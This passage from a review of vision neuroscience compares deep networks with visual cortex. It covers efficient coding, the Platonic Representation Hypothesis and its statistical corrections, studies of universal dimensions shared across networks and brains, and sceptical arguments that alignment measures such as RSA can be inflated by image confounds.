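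Two comparisons strengthen the argument. The principal components of natural patches are mostly blurry waves that cover the whole patch and don't resemble any known receptive field in the cortex. Noise with the same spectrum as natural images gives the same components, because they depend only on pairwise correlations. Olshausen and Field also ran their algorithm on artificial images. It learned single pixels from images made of scattered bright pixels, and gratings from images made of gratings. So the edges appeared because natural images contain them, not because they were built into the algorithm.

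The learned functions match V1 well but not exactly. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells, and they responded to a somewhat narrower range of scales. The model also covered only still images, but later researchers applied a closely related method to short blocks of film and obtained filters that preferred one direction of motion, as many V1 neurons do.

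### Repeating efficient coding through a hierarchy

Olshausen and Field ended by asking whether the statistical structure left over by their code could explain neurons further along the visual pathway. Plenty of structure remains. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe pairs of edge filters whose responses are uncorrelated but still dependent, because when one responds strongly, the other's response varies more. No further weighted sum can remove this dependence, which arises partly because objects hide one another, whereas the model treats a picture as a sum of parts. Dividing each response by the activity of neighbouring filters removes the dependence and also reproduces the way stimuli outside a V1 neuron's preferred region can suppress its response.

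This suggests one way to extend the natural-image account to deep networks, in which each layer does to the previous layer's output what V1 does to its input. In a more ambitious version, capable networks recover the actual causes of images, such as objects and materials, and agree with each other because they represent the same world. The first version predicts that repeated compression needs no labels and works best in early areas, where the brain still has reason to keep most of the information. The second predicts that recovery of causes improves as networks become more capable and extends to the areas that represent objects.

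In *Rapid unsupervised alignment with the natural image manifold*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2025) built a compressing network. Each layer expanded its input with a fixed set of filters, then compressed the result onto the main principal components of its responses to 100,000 photographs. The network used no labels, and no error signal passed backwards between layers. Up to its intermediate layers, it predicted human ventral-stream fMRI responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset as well as a network conventionally trained on object labels did. An untrained network did much worse.

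The untrained network lacked only the learned compression, so the improvement must come from learning on photographs. But the researchers deliberately built convolution and filters for different scales into the architecture. These fixed filters already supplied much of what principal components miss, which may explain why principal components were enough here but not in Olshausen and Field's comparison. The result also holds only up to the intermediate layers, which is as far as efficient coding would be expected to work.

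Simoncelli and Olshausen had already identified the reason when they wrote that the theory's most serious weakness is that it ignores both the task and the limits of neural hardware. Efficient coding requires the brain to represent information efficiently, but it doesn't specify which information. Keeping nearly everything is a sensible aim for the eye and V1, but much less so for IT, because a faithful copy of the image would preserve the variations that IT tolerates.

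### Shared weights in convolutional networks

If natural images determine what a network learns, networks trained on different collections of photographs should end up alike. Researchers usually look for this similarity in the networks' responses. Chen and Bonner (2025), for example, found that dimensions shared by many networks also tend to match the human visual cortex. Guth and Ménard (2024) looked at the weights instead in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*.

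A layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring positions in the image, and it also combines channels, the features detected at each position. Guth and Ménard separated these two operations in VGG networks, a standard convolutional design, and computed the principal components of the learned filters that combine positions. From the second layer on, roughly the same few patterns appeared at every depth, for three filter sizes and three photograph collections. The patterns appeared even when the researchers replaced the correct labels with random ones.

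Comparing the channel weights takes more care, because two networks can encode the same features with differently arranged units. Guth and Ménard therefore found the rotation that best matched one network's responses to the other's, and applied it to the next layer's weights before comparing them. Their similarity score is 0 for randomly rotated weights and about 1 when the weights differ no more than expected from the limited number of neurons. Networks trained on different photographs had similar weights through a range of layers, even when the photographs shared no object categories. The similarity faded towards the output, where each network specialises in its own categories.

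The channels, however, differed between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels. Their similarity was only about 0.2, although both networks had seen the same photographs. Two networks trained on different sets of random labels resembled each other closely up to the fifth layer. Random labels force a network to memorise pictures instead of finding what the members of a category share, so the training objective clearly affected the weights.

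The study only partly supports the natural-image account. All the data sets consisted of photographs and all the networks had the same basic design, so the shared weights could reflect the images, the architecture or both. The random-label result also shows that the same images don't always lead to the same encoding.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the idea that networks recover the causes of their data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences are the shadows in this analogy, and the hypothesis is that as networks improve, they converge on the same statistical model of the one reality that produces both, even if their architectures, objectives and types of data differ.

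Huh and colleagues tested whether better networks are more alike. They measured similarity by nearest neighbours. For each of *n* images, they found the *k* images that network *A* treats as most similar to it, did the same for network *B*, and counted how many appeared in both lists:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^A_k(i)\cap N^B_k(i)|}{k}$$

In a comparison of 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets, the models whose features worked well on many other visual tasks were similar to one another, while the weaker ones varied more.

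They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. More detailed captions also raised the agreement, as expected if it depends on how much the picture and text have in common. But the agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the 1,024 pairs, this means that about 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours were shared on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

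Huh and colleagues suggest several causes of convergence. One is the contravariance principle, which they apply to training examples as well as tasks. They also suggest that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation available, and that deep networks tend to favour simple solutions. When they discuss the brain, they credit similarities in both the task and the data. Their hypothesis therefore supports the natural-image account, but it attributes convergence to tasks and network size as well as to data.

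They also give a mathematical argument for one family of objectives. Contrastive networks learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data and a flexible enough network $f$, the similarity it assigns to observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ is

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

The fraction compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance, and *c* is a constant. If snow and skis each appear in 1% of moments and together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm is 3.9. Suppose every event has exactly one picture and one description. The words "snow" and "skis" would then occur together as often as pictures of them do, so a network trained on text would learn the same similarities as one trained on images.

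The argument depends heavily on that one-to-one assumption, which Huh and colleagues admit real data don't satisfy. A photograph can't express a belief in free speech, and a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. In vision, a white wall in shadow and a grey wall in bright light can also produce the same pixels, so a network could learn perfectly which images occur together and still not recover the materials that produced them.

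A rival view of learning explains why networks might agree without recovering causes. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that brains and deep networks fit very many examples and interpolate between them, without modelling the rules that generated the examples. They describe a face-recognition network trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people. It recognises new people almost perfectly because its training pictures densely cover the range of human faces. Hasson and colleagues expect that the network would do worse on East Asian faces if trained only on Western ones. On this view, a network's internal organisation still reflects the structure of the world, but only where the network has seen enough examples.

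### Which kind of agreement survives correction

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) challenged the evidence for convergence by showing that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. When a network has many units relative to the number of test images, some measures give a positive score even for unrelated responses. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers also inflates the score, and more so for deeper networks, because they have more pairs to choose from (288 for two networks with 12 and 24 layers).

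They correct for this by shuffling the pairing of images and captions, which destroys any real relation, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They set the new zero at the score that only 5% of shuffled runs exceed, and rescale the scores above it so that the maximum stays at 1. If the real score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

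Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and asked how closely similarity tracked the language model's ability, before and after the correction:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All similarities between images | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
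| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Which images are neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend weakened greatly for measures of overall geometry but hardly changed for measures of nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues had mainly used nearest neighbours, so their main result still holds. Gröger and colleagues say they are refining the hypothesis, not refuting it. In their version, which they name after Aristotle, networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or on exact distances.

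In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that this contrast mixes up two differences. The neighbour measure is local and ignores the size of distances, while the geometric measures are global and depend on it. To separate the two, they built a global measure that ignores the size of distances. For each network, they link the closest pair of images, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link between images that are already connected, until a single tree joins all the images. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

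After Gröger and colleagues' correction, this global measure also generally rose with model ability. When You and colleagues also required the shared links to have similar lengths, agreement fell at both scales, and the trend flattened as the requirement became stricter. Their results suggest that networks agree much more about which images are related, both locally and across the whole set, than about how strongly they are related.

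These studies compare networks with each other, so they don't show how closely networks match brains. But they suggest that the choice of measure will matter for that comparison too, because a high RSA score requires more than agreement about which images belong together.

### Image statistics need an objective

The natural-image account faces a deeper difficulty because its classic models also have training objectives. The quantity $E$ in sparse coding is one, and Olshausen and Field describe preserving information and being sparse as "two global objectives". Their comparisons show that the learned features depend on both the images and the objective. Natural image patches yielded edges under the sparse objective but blurry waves when the objective was to capture as much variance as possible. The sparse objective yielded edges from photographs but gratings from images made of gratings.

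The temporal prediction model in *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* shows the same entanglement in a larger network. It has three groups of units, which stand for V1, V2 and MT. The first group learns to predict the next frame of a film, the second to predict the first group's next activity, and the third to predict the second's. The training objective is

$$L=\lambda Z+(1-\beta)E_1+\beta(E_2+E_3)$$

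Here $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ are the three groups' squared prediction errors, and $Z$ is the total size of the connection weights, which the objective keeps small. The researchers set β to 0.1, so that predicting the film itself counted most. The films were short, low-resolution clips from about two and a half hours of wildlife video.

When the network learned from intact clips, many units in the first group developed edge-like filters similar to those of simple cells. The researchers then shuffled the frames within each clip and trained the network again. Its filters lost their clear structure, although the frames themselves, the architecture and the formula for the objective had not changed. The useful structure must therefore have depended on the regularities of natural motion.

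Shuffling the frames changes both the image statistics and what the objective can achieve. In random order, past frames give little guidance about the next one, so a network that learns by predicting has little to learn. The result seems to favor image statistics, but the experiment can't separate their effect from the objective's, because the objective works only by exploiting those statistics.

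Changing the objective while keeping the films intact also made a difference. A model with the same architecture that learned to reproduce the current frame, instead of predicting a later one, fitted the mouse recordings less well. Its responses to moving patterns were also less like those of macaque neurons. The researchers also varied the target in steps from the current frame to 42 milliseconds ahead. On a combined measure of tuning, the version with no delay matched the neural data least and the version with the longest delay matched them best. The researchers conclude that the objective is particularly important, while architecture and training data also contribute. They believe, but do not claim to have shown, that any rich enough collection of natural film would give broadly similar results.

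Defenders of the natural-image account can accept that learning needs some objective. They could still claim that any sensible objective that takes its targets from the input, without reference to object categories or behaviour, will produce similar results when applied to natural images. Sparseness, compression and prediction are all objectives of this kind. The temporal prediction results count against the strongest form of that claim, because reproducing the current frame is also a sensible objective that uses no labels, and it led to a worse match with the cortex than predicting future frames did.

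## Evidence that different networks learn the same dimensions

Even if networks agree with one another, a network might match the visual cortex only through features specific to its own architecture or objective. Chen and Bonner (2025) tested this possibility in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They took more than 200,000 dimensions from networks of many designs and measured how well other networks and human brain activity could each predict them.

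### A universality score and a brain similarity score

The dimensions are principal components. Chen and Bonner recorded each network layer's responses to 72,128 everyday photographs, reduced each channel to its strongest response anywhere in the image (global max pooling), and then computed all the components. Each dimension therefore reflects which features an image contains but not where they are.

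They then turned to 872 other photographs. For a dimension *d*, they fitted a ridge regression that predicted its value for each photograph from the responses of a second network, using all that network's sampled layers at once. The correlation between predicted and actual values on held-out photographs is $r_{d,j}$ for network *j*. They repeated this with each of the *m* other networks in the set and took the median:

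$$\text{Universality}(d)=\mathrm{median}\left(r_{d,1},\,r_{d,2},\dots,r_{d,m}\right)$$

If five other networks predict a dimension with correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, its universality is the median, 0.7. If the third correlation were 0.1 instead, the universality would fall to 0.1. So a dimension that only a minority of the other networks share gets a low score, even if those networks reproduce it exactly.

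The second score puts people in the place of the other networks. Here $b_{d,i}$ is the same kind of correlation, with the fMRI responses of person *i* as the predictors:

$$\text{Brain similarity}(d)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} b_{d,i}$$

The eight people are the participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Each contributed about 15,000 voxels, covering all the cortex that responded reliably to pictures. Some did not complete all their sessions, so only 872 of the 1,000 shared photographs were seen by all eight.

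This regression runs in the opposite direction from linear predictivity. A high score means that brain activity carries the information in that one dimension. It doesn't show how much of the brain's activity the network accounts for.

### Four sets of networks

Chen and Bonner computed both scores in four sets of networks, three trained and one untrained. Within each set, only one thing varied:

| Set | What differs | Dimensions | Correlation between the two scores | The same, controlling for component rank |
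|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18s that learned to classify small photographs | Random starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 networks that learned to classify ImageNet photographs | Architecture | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 ResNet-50s that learned from ImageNet photographs | Training objective | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18s | Random weights | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

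ResNet-18 is a smaller version of ResNet-50. The 19 architectures included convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers, which combine information across patches of an image without convolution or a transformer's attention mechanism. The nine objectives included naming objects, matching different views of the same photograph, estimating how far an image had been rotated, and solving jigsaw puzzles.

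In all three trained sets, most dimensions scored near zero on both universality and brain similarity, meaning they were peculiar to one network and not shared with the brain. A small group scored high on both. Very few combined low universality with high brain similarity, as a feature would if the brain shared it but only one type of architecture or objective could produce it. The scarcity of such dimensions is the study's best evidence against the idea that particular design choices make networks brain-like.

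A network's largest components tend to be the most universal, and they may also be the easiest to predict from brain activity, so component size could produce some of the correlation between universality and brain similarity. Chen and Bonner therefore removed the effect of each component's rank by size and correlated what was left. The correlations fell by roughly a third to a half but stayed clearly above zero, so size explains a good part of the original link but not all of it. In the trained sets, universality accounts for 8% to 16% of the variation in brain similarity that rank leaves unexplained (the squares of the remaining correlations).

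Universality and brain similarity correlated most strongly, at 0.84, in the 20 untrained networks, which started from the same random seeds as the trained ResNet-18s. A high correlation is therefore not evidence of learning on its own. Both scores measure how easily a linear regression predicts the same dimension, so dimensions that are easy to predict will tend to do well on both, whether or not they result from training. But even the most universal dimensions of the untrained networks had much lower brain similarity than those of the trained networks. Brain similarity climbs steeply among the most universal dimensions of the trained networks, while in the untrained networks it rises gently in a nearly straight line. Natural images passing through random filters do produce shared dimensions, but the more brain-like ones appear only after training.

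The pattern held in every layer, in each of the eight people and in several regions of visual cortex. It also held when Chen and Bonner dropped the regression and matched each dimension to the single best unit or voxel in the other system, so the flexibility of a fitted regression can't have produced it.

### What the shared dimensions encode, and how few of them RSA needs

Networks have long been known to share features such as edges and brightness in their first layers. To test whether universal dimensions capture more than this, Chen and Bonner examined the layer just before the output in the nine networks with different objectives. The 100 most universal dimensions in that layer grouped photographs of people, sports, animals and food. They also matched numerical summaries of captions that people had written for the same photographs, with an RSA score of 0.37, compared with 0.00 for the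 100 least universal dimensions and 0.05 for the 100 most universal dimensions of the untrained networks. The untrained networks' universal dimensions mostly followed coarse gradients of light and dark.

The most quoted result uses RSA. Chen and Bonner split the 872 photographs in half, chose each network's best layer on one half, and scored that layer against the brain on the other. They then rebuilt the layer's responses from its 10 most universal dimensions, and again from only 5. The scores hardly fell, and in the three sets of trained networks they rose slightly.

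This is less surprising than it sounds, because the most universal dimensions are usually among the large components that dominate RSA scores, although some of the ten largest components have low universality. The natural control would be to reduce each network to its ten largest components, regardless of their universality, and see whether the score holds up just as well.

In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024) found that visual cortex spreads information about natural scenes over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, many of which different people share. An RSA score that holds up after nearly everything in a layer is removed therefore doesn't mean that visual cortex needs only five or ten dimensions. It mainly shows that RSA was using little of that layer.

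### What the three trained sets hold constant

Chen and Bonner conclude that the details of architecture and task play a relatively minor role in shaping the brain-aligned part of a network. Their evidence supports this only partly, because they never varied architecture and objective together. The 19 architectures in one set all learned to name ImageNet objects, so the shared objective could explain why they agreed. The nine objectives in the other set were all used to train ResNet-50, so the shared architecture could explain the agreement there. The photographs are the only thing the two sets have in common, so they are an attractive explanation, but the sets were not designed to test it.

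A small additional analysis compared four networks with the same architecture and objective, each trained on a different set of photographs (objects, complex scenes, faces or places). The networks still shared a subset of dimensions, and these were again the most brain-like. Chen and Bonner call this result preliminary.

Networks within each set still differed a good deal in their RSA scores, and many dimensions had middling values on both measures. A network can therefore have the universal dimensions but represent them badly, so it is still worth asking which designs do better.

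Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar conclusion by varying the stimuli. In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, they developed a way of finding sentences and images on which high-performing networks agree strongly or weakly. For both language and vision, the networks aligned better with the brain on stimuli where they agreed more with each other. They interpret this as networks and brains converging on the same representations. The language result adds to Chen and Bonner's work, which included no networks that handled text. But selecting stimuli for agreement also changes what the stimuli are like. A picture with one obvious subject might produce clearer responses in both networks and brains, which could raise agreement among networks and alignment with the brain without any deeper convergence.

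### Putting names to the shared dimensions

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 networks that varied in architecture, objective and training images. Of these, 99 were convolutional, 51 were transformers, 9 were MLP-Mixers and 3 were hybrids. Bonner also co-wrote this study, so it isn't a fully independent check. Each network processed 22,248 pictures from the THINGS database, 12 for each kind of object, and the researchers used the responses of the layer just before the output.

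They replaced principal components with a decomposition that is easier to interpret. First they computed the similarity of every pair of pictures *i* and *j* within each network:

$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\|z_i-z_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is the layer's response to picture *i*, and σ controls how fast similarity falls as responses move apart. Identical responses get a similarity of 1 and very different ones get a value close to 0. They then looked for a table *W*, with a row for each picture and 50 columns, that reproduces these similarities without using any negative numbers:

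$$\min_{W\ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|S-WW^{\top}\right\|_F^2$$

This is non-negative factorisation. Each column of *W* is a dimension, and each entry is how strongly a picture expresses it. Suppose a dog picture has 0.8 on one dimension and 0.3 on a second, and a cat picture has 0.7 and 0. Their predicted similarity is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56. Because no entry is negative, dimensions can only add to a similarity, which tends to make each one correspond to a recognisable group of pictures.

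Every network's columns cover the same pictures in the same order, so Mahner and colleagues could compare them without regression. They paired the 50 dimensions of one network one-to-one with the 50 of another to maximize total similarity, measured by the squared cosine, which is 1 when two columns are proportional. They corrected each score for chance by shuffling the pictures, much as Gröger and colleagues did, and averaged it over the other 161 networks.

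This test is stricter than Chen and Bonner's because a dimension has to reappear as an individual dimension in another network. Chen and Bonner count a dimension as shared if any weighted mixture of the other network's units can predict it. The highest score was 0.54, compared with a typical agreement of 0.84 when the researchers decomposed a single network several times from different random starts, so even the most universal dimensions reappear only in part.

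To find out what the dimensions meant, the researchers chose 1,059 representative ones from the full 8,100 and recruited people online to judge them. For each dimension, raters saw the 64 pictures that expressed it most strongly and said whether the pictures shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. The majority verdict was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal, 80% of which were judged to have a shared concept, with or without a shared appearance. The raters often disagreed. The typical rater matched the majority verdict about two-thirds of the time, and when the raters were split into two halves, the halves reached the same majority verdict 57% of the time. But a check without human raters supported the same conclusion. Word embeddings, which represent the meanings of category names as lists of numbers, predicted universal dimensions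 much better than specific ones, while simple image statistics such as colour and contrast predicted both about equally.

Mahner and colleagues also found that universal dimensions mattered no more than specific ones for reproducing a network's similarities, which seems to conflict with Chen and Bonner's RSA result. They removed a dimension and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the similarities. The typical correlation within a network between this loss and the dimension's universality was 0.08. The two studies used different decompositions, and principal components by design pack as much variance as possible into the first few. Whether a few universal dimensions carry a network's representational geometry may therefore depend on how one divides the network into dimensions.

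### The objective in the controlled comparisons

Since the 162 networks vary in many ways at once, Mahner and colleagues selected subsets that differ in one respect and are roughly matched in the others. They scored each network by the average universality of its 50 dimensions. The effect size ω² estimates how much of the variation in this score group membership explains, and *g* is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations.

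| What varies | Networks compared | Effect size | *p* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 ImageNet classifiers of four types | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Objective | 23 Taskonomy networks, grouped by type of task | ω² = 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| Objective | 10 self-supervised ResNet-50s, contrastive or not | *g* = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| Objective | 9 transformers trained on images alone, with captions, or both ways | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
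| Training images | 12 networks trained on a smaller or larger ImageNet | *g* = −0.18 | above 0.99 |

Universality was also not reliably related to a network's size or its accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers conclude that no single design factor accounts for universality.

Even with that conclusion, the table suggests that the objective matters. The estimated effect of architecture is small, although its confidence interval reaches 0.29. All three estimates for the objective are large. Only one is statistically significant, but the other two come from ten and nine networks, and a corrected test on so few will miss quite large effects. Mahner and colleagues say that the objective may "slightly modulate" universality in some subsets, but "slightly" understates an effect that explains an estimated 60% of the variation.

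The significant result comes from Taskonomy, a benchmark of ResNet-50s trained on the same images for 25 tasks. The test leaves out two networks that were the only ones of their task type. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained to estimate three-dimensional structure, then other geometric properties, and finally those trained on two-dimensional tasks. The network trained to remove noise from images came last. It scored 0.125 below the object classifier, a gap nearly two-thirds as large as the whole collection's average universality of about 0.20.

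But the whole Taskonomy family scored low. Its four groups averaged between 0.05 and 0.12, so even the group trained to name things fell well below the collection's average. Architecture can't be the reason, since the Taskonomy networks are ResNet-50s, which are common elsewhere in the collection. Mahner and colleagues blame the narrowness of the training, and the photographs are a likely cause. They show the interiors of buildings, so the networks had little chance to learn about animals, food or vehicles, which universal dimensions tend to represent. The scores of four other networks that differed only in their training photographs fit this explanation. The one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, the one trained on places 0.086, and the two trained on varied objects 0.102 and 0.106. The sets of photographs also differed in size, so variety may not be the only cause.

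The two findings about Taskonomy are therefore compatible. A narrow set of pictures seems to lower the score of every network in the family, and the objective strongly influences how the networks rank within it.

The overall finding also depends on which networks are in the collection. Universality is an average over the other 161 networks, most of which learned to name objects, match photographs to captions or recognise different views of the same picture. All these objectives reward a network for representing what a photograph shows. Networks trained to remove noise might share many dimensions with each other, but the collection has few of them, so this agreement would add little to their universality. Mahner and colleagues showed that their rankings hold up when they drop random networks or whole architecture families. They did not drop whole families of objectives, which would test whether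 the rankings depend on the mix of objectives.

One of their experiments suggests that the training signal can raise universality. They compared nine networks that other researchers had trained further to match human judgments of similarity with the original versions. Universality rose in eight of the nine, from 0.203 to 0.258 on average. Overall, the evidence suggests that among networks that learn from varied photographs to represent their content, the remaining design choices make little difference to which dimensions emerge. Changing the objective or the pictures more drastically does matter.

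### Monkey neurons and human judgments

Mahner and colleagues then asked whether networks with more universal dimensions are also more brain-like. They used ridge regression on each network's 50 dimensions to predict the response at each of 298 recording sites in the IT cortex of two macaques that had seen the same 22,248 pictures. Across the 162 networks, average universality correlated with the accuracy of these predictions at 0.74.

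They also used about 4.6 million human judgments in which people saw three objects and chose the odd one out. Without any fitting, they took the network's choice to be the object left over after pairing the two most similar ones, and counted how often it matched the person's choice. The match rate had a correlation of 0.76 with universality.

Correlations across such a mixed collection can mislead, because a group of weak networks that do badly on everything is enough to produce one. A comparison within each network avoids this problem. The researchers split each network's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half and tested the halves separately. The more universal half had a consistent but modest advantage. It predicted IT significantly better, and it was right on 42% of the human judgments, compared with 37% for the less universal half and 33% for guessing.

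Universal dimensions and IT both tend to follow object categories, so categories alone could explain the match between them. The researchers measured how far each network's dimensions sorted pictures by category and removed this from the comparison. The correlation with IT barely changed, at 0.76, but the correlation with human judgments dropped to 0.58. This control removed only an average for each network, which doesn't strip the category structure out of its dimensions. The researchers also tried to measure universality within single categories, but 12 pictures per category were too few to give a score above chance.

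Their untrained networks, one for each of 79 architectures, had a universality of 0.047 when measured against the trained collection, compared with 0.030 for random noise. Their universality measured against one another was 0.223, so they share structure, but not the structure that training produces. How much of this shared structure a network had was unrelated to how well it predicted IT (a correlation of 0.06) but correlated with its success on the odd-one-out judgments (0.67). Something in the architectures or the images favours dimensions that help to predict human judgments, even before any learning.

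### Limits that apply to both studies

Both scores measure how common a dimension is among the networks studied, so they depend on which networks are included. Chen and Bonner point out that if researchers trained a set of networks to count the red pixels in an image, the count would score as highly universal within that set but have little in common with the brain. Both studies drew their networks mainly from computer vision, where engineers have kept the designs that do useful things with photographs, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection leans towards tasks that people find useful. Other evidence is needed to tell whether such networks agree because useful tasks are hard or because the images are the same.

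Pooling also limits what Chen and Bonner could find. They kept only each channel's strongest response and discarded its position in the image, so a dog on the left and a dog on the right can produce the same values. They did this to compare the kinds of feature that networks represent. But convolutional networks and transformers differ most obviously in how they combine information from different positions, so pooling may have hidden differences due to architecture. It also removes much of what early visual cortex encodes.

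Finally, nearly all the trained networks in both studies learned from photographs of the natural or built world. Even the four networks with different "visual diets" learned from faces, places and objects, which share the basic statistics of natural images. Chen and Bonner note that nobody yet knows whether the same dimensions would appear with other kinds of images, such as drawings.

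## The sceptical case: the measures may be too loose

The case for architecture and objective and the case for natural images both treat a high alignment score as a sign that a network and a brain have something important in common. Sceptics doubt that it is. If a network can score well without processing images as the brain does, then a change in score after a change in architecture shows only that architecture affects the score, not that the network has become more or less like a brain.

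### Confounds in the images

The best-known version of the argument is *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022), which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published in 2023 with replies from other researchers. Bowers and colleagues borrow the example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts what a mechanical clock will show although the two work in entirely different ways. Similarly, a network that predicts brain responses might work quite differently from the brain.

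Bowers and colleagues describe the usual studies of alignment as prediction-based experiments, in which the images differ in many ways, including category, colour, texture and size, and researchers average over these differences to get one score. Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they match recordings and behaviour, works this way. Some of its monkey recordings come from an experiment that deliberately varied the size, position and orientation of objects, but the benchmark gives each network a single number for all the pictures. In a controlled experiment, researchers would change one feature at a time to find out which features the prediction depends on.

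This matters because features go together in photographs. Suppose that a site in IT responds only to an object's shape, *s*, that a network layer encodes only its texture, *t*, and that a single number describes each. A regression from the layer to the site then scores

$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat{w}\,t,\;s)=|\mathrm{corr}(t,s)|$$

If shape and texture correlate at 0.8 across the pictures, the network scores about 0.8 even though its only information about shape comes from texture. Testing on held-out images doesn't reveal the problem, because they have the same correlation. The score would fall sharply only on pictures in which shape and texture varied independently.

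The example is plausible. People shown a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant call it a cat, while networks trained on ImageNet often classify it by its texture.

Dujmović and colleagues showed in 2022 that confounds can also raise RSA scores. They added a small patch of pixels to photographs of objects, and the patch's position revealed the object's category. A network trained on these photographs learned to use the patch. In one version, the researchers placed the patches far apart for categories that macaque IT represents very differently and close together for categories that it represents similarly. The network's RSA score with IT then matched those of networks trained on ImageNet and clean photographs. The experiment shows that a high score is possible without a shared mechanism, but it doesn't show that this happens often, because the researchers used the IT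 recordings to position the patches.

Whether good scores hold for different images is a better guide to ordinary practice. In a 2021 study that Bowers and colleagues cite, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam compared many networks with human fMRI responses to familiar and unfamiliar objects. RSA scores for familiar objects were high only between early layers and V1, and no layer scored well in any area for unfamiliar objects.

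*How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024) reports a similar gap in recordings from V4 in three macaques. The monkeys saw rendered objects against natural backgrounds, as well as abstract patterns generated by an optimisation procedure. The researchers fitted regressions from 38 networks to the responses to the object pictures, then tested them on new pictures of both kinds. With ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses exceeded 0.6 at 85% of sites for the object pictures but only 38% for the patterns.

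They also fitted a regression to the patterns. It predicted responses to other patterns fairly well but failed almost completely on the object pictures. The network's units therefore carried useful information about both kinds of image, but the weights that worked for one kind didn't work for the other. Sceptics would expect this if each set of weights relied on correlations peculiar to its own images. The result also qualifies the success of researchers who used networks to design images that drive neurons strongly, since responses to such images are harder to predict. Trained networks still beat untrained ones on both kinds of image, so the scores are still informative.

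Even with perfectly chosen images, a similarity measure can largely miss some of what a network computes. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks that learned two tasks at once from 32 binary inputs. The easy task was to report the value of one input, and the hard one was to report whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks mastered both, but in the last layer before the output, the easy task accounted for more than half of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Under RSA, a network that did both tasks looked very similar to a network that did only the easy one, and very different from a network that did only the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task didn't even look much like each other.

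A high RSA score may thus mean that two systems share whatever is easy to learn, even if they differ in harder computations that matter just as much. This concern applies to the universal dimensions that Chen and Bonner found, because those dimensions tend to be among a network's largest components.

### The published replies

Golan and colleagues accept that current networks fail to explain many findings from psychology, but they don't think researchers must choose between benchmarks and controlled experiments, since both test a model's predictions. A controlled experiment limits confounds, but it depends on a theorist's guess about what matters and may miss what makes vision difficult in realistic conditions. Large collections of natural images cover far more of those conditions. They concede that such collections may give inconclusive results, because nobody designed them to decide between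 mechanisms. They add that networks are unusually easy to test severely, since they accept any picture as input, including pictures designed to expose their failures. When researchers discovered that networks rely on texture, others developed training methods that make them rely more on large-scale structure.

In *Let's move forward* (2023), DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues object that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative model. DiCarlo's group plans to add further comparisons to Brain-Score. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos take a middle position in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023). They argue that we shouldn't trust an explanation that predicts nothing, and that prediction alone doesn't add understanding.

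In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues reply to commentators that they never proposed abandoning networks. They regard the ability to process photographs as a bonus and judge a model by how much it explains. They also note that few of the commentators discussed confounds.

One commentary, by Love and Mok, cited a more direct test. Sexton and Love recorded the brain's response to a picture, transformed it linearly and substituted it for the response of a layer inside a network. The network then named objects better than chance, which suggests the two representations are partly interchangeable. Bowers and colleagues reply that accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to under 2% in the other. They add that a linear transformation could turn a code for shape into something like a code for texture, so the confound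 remains.

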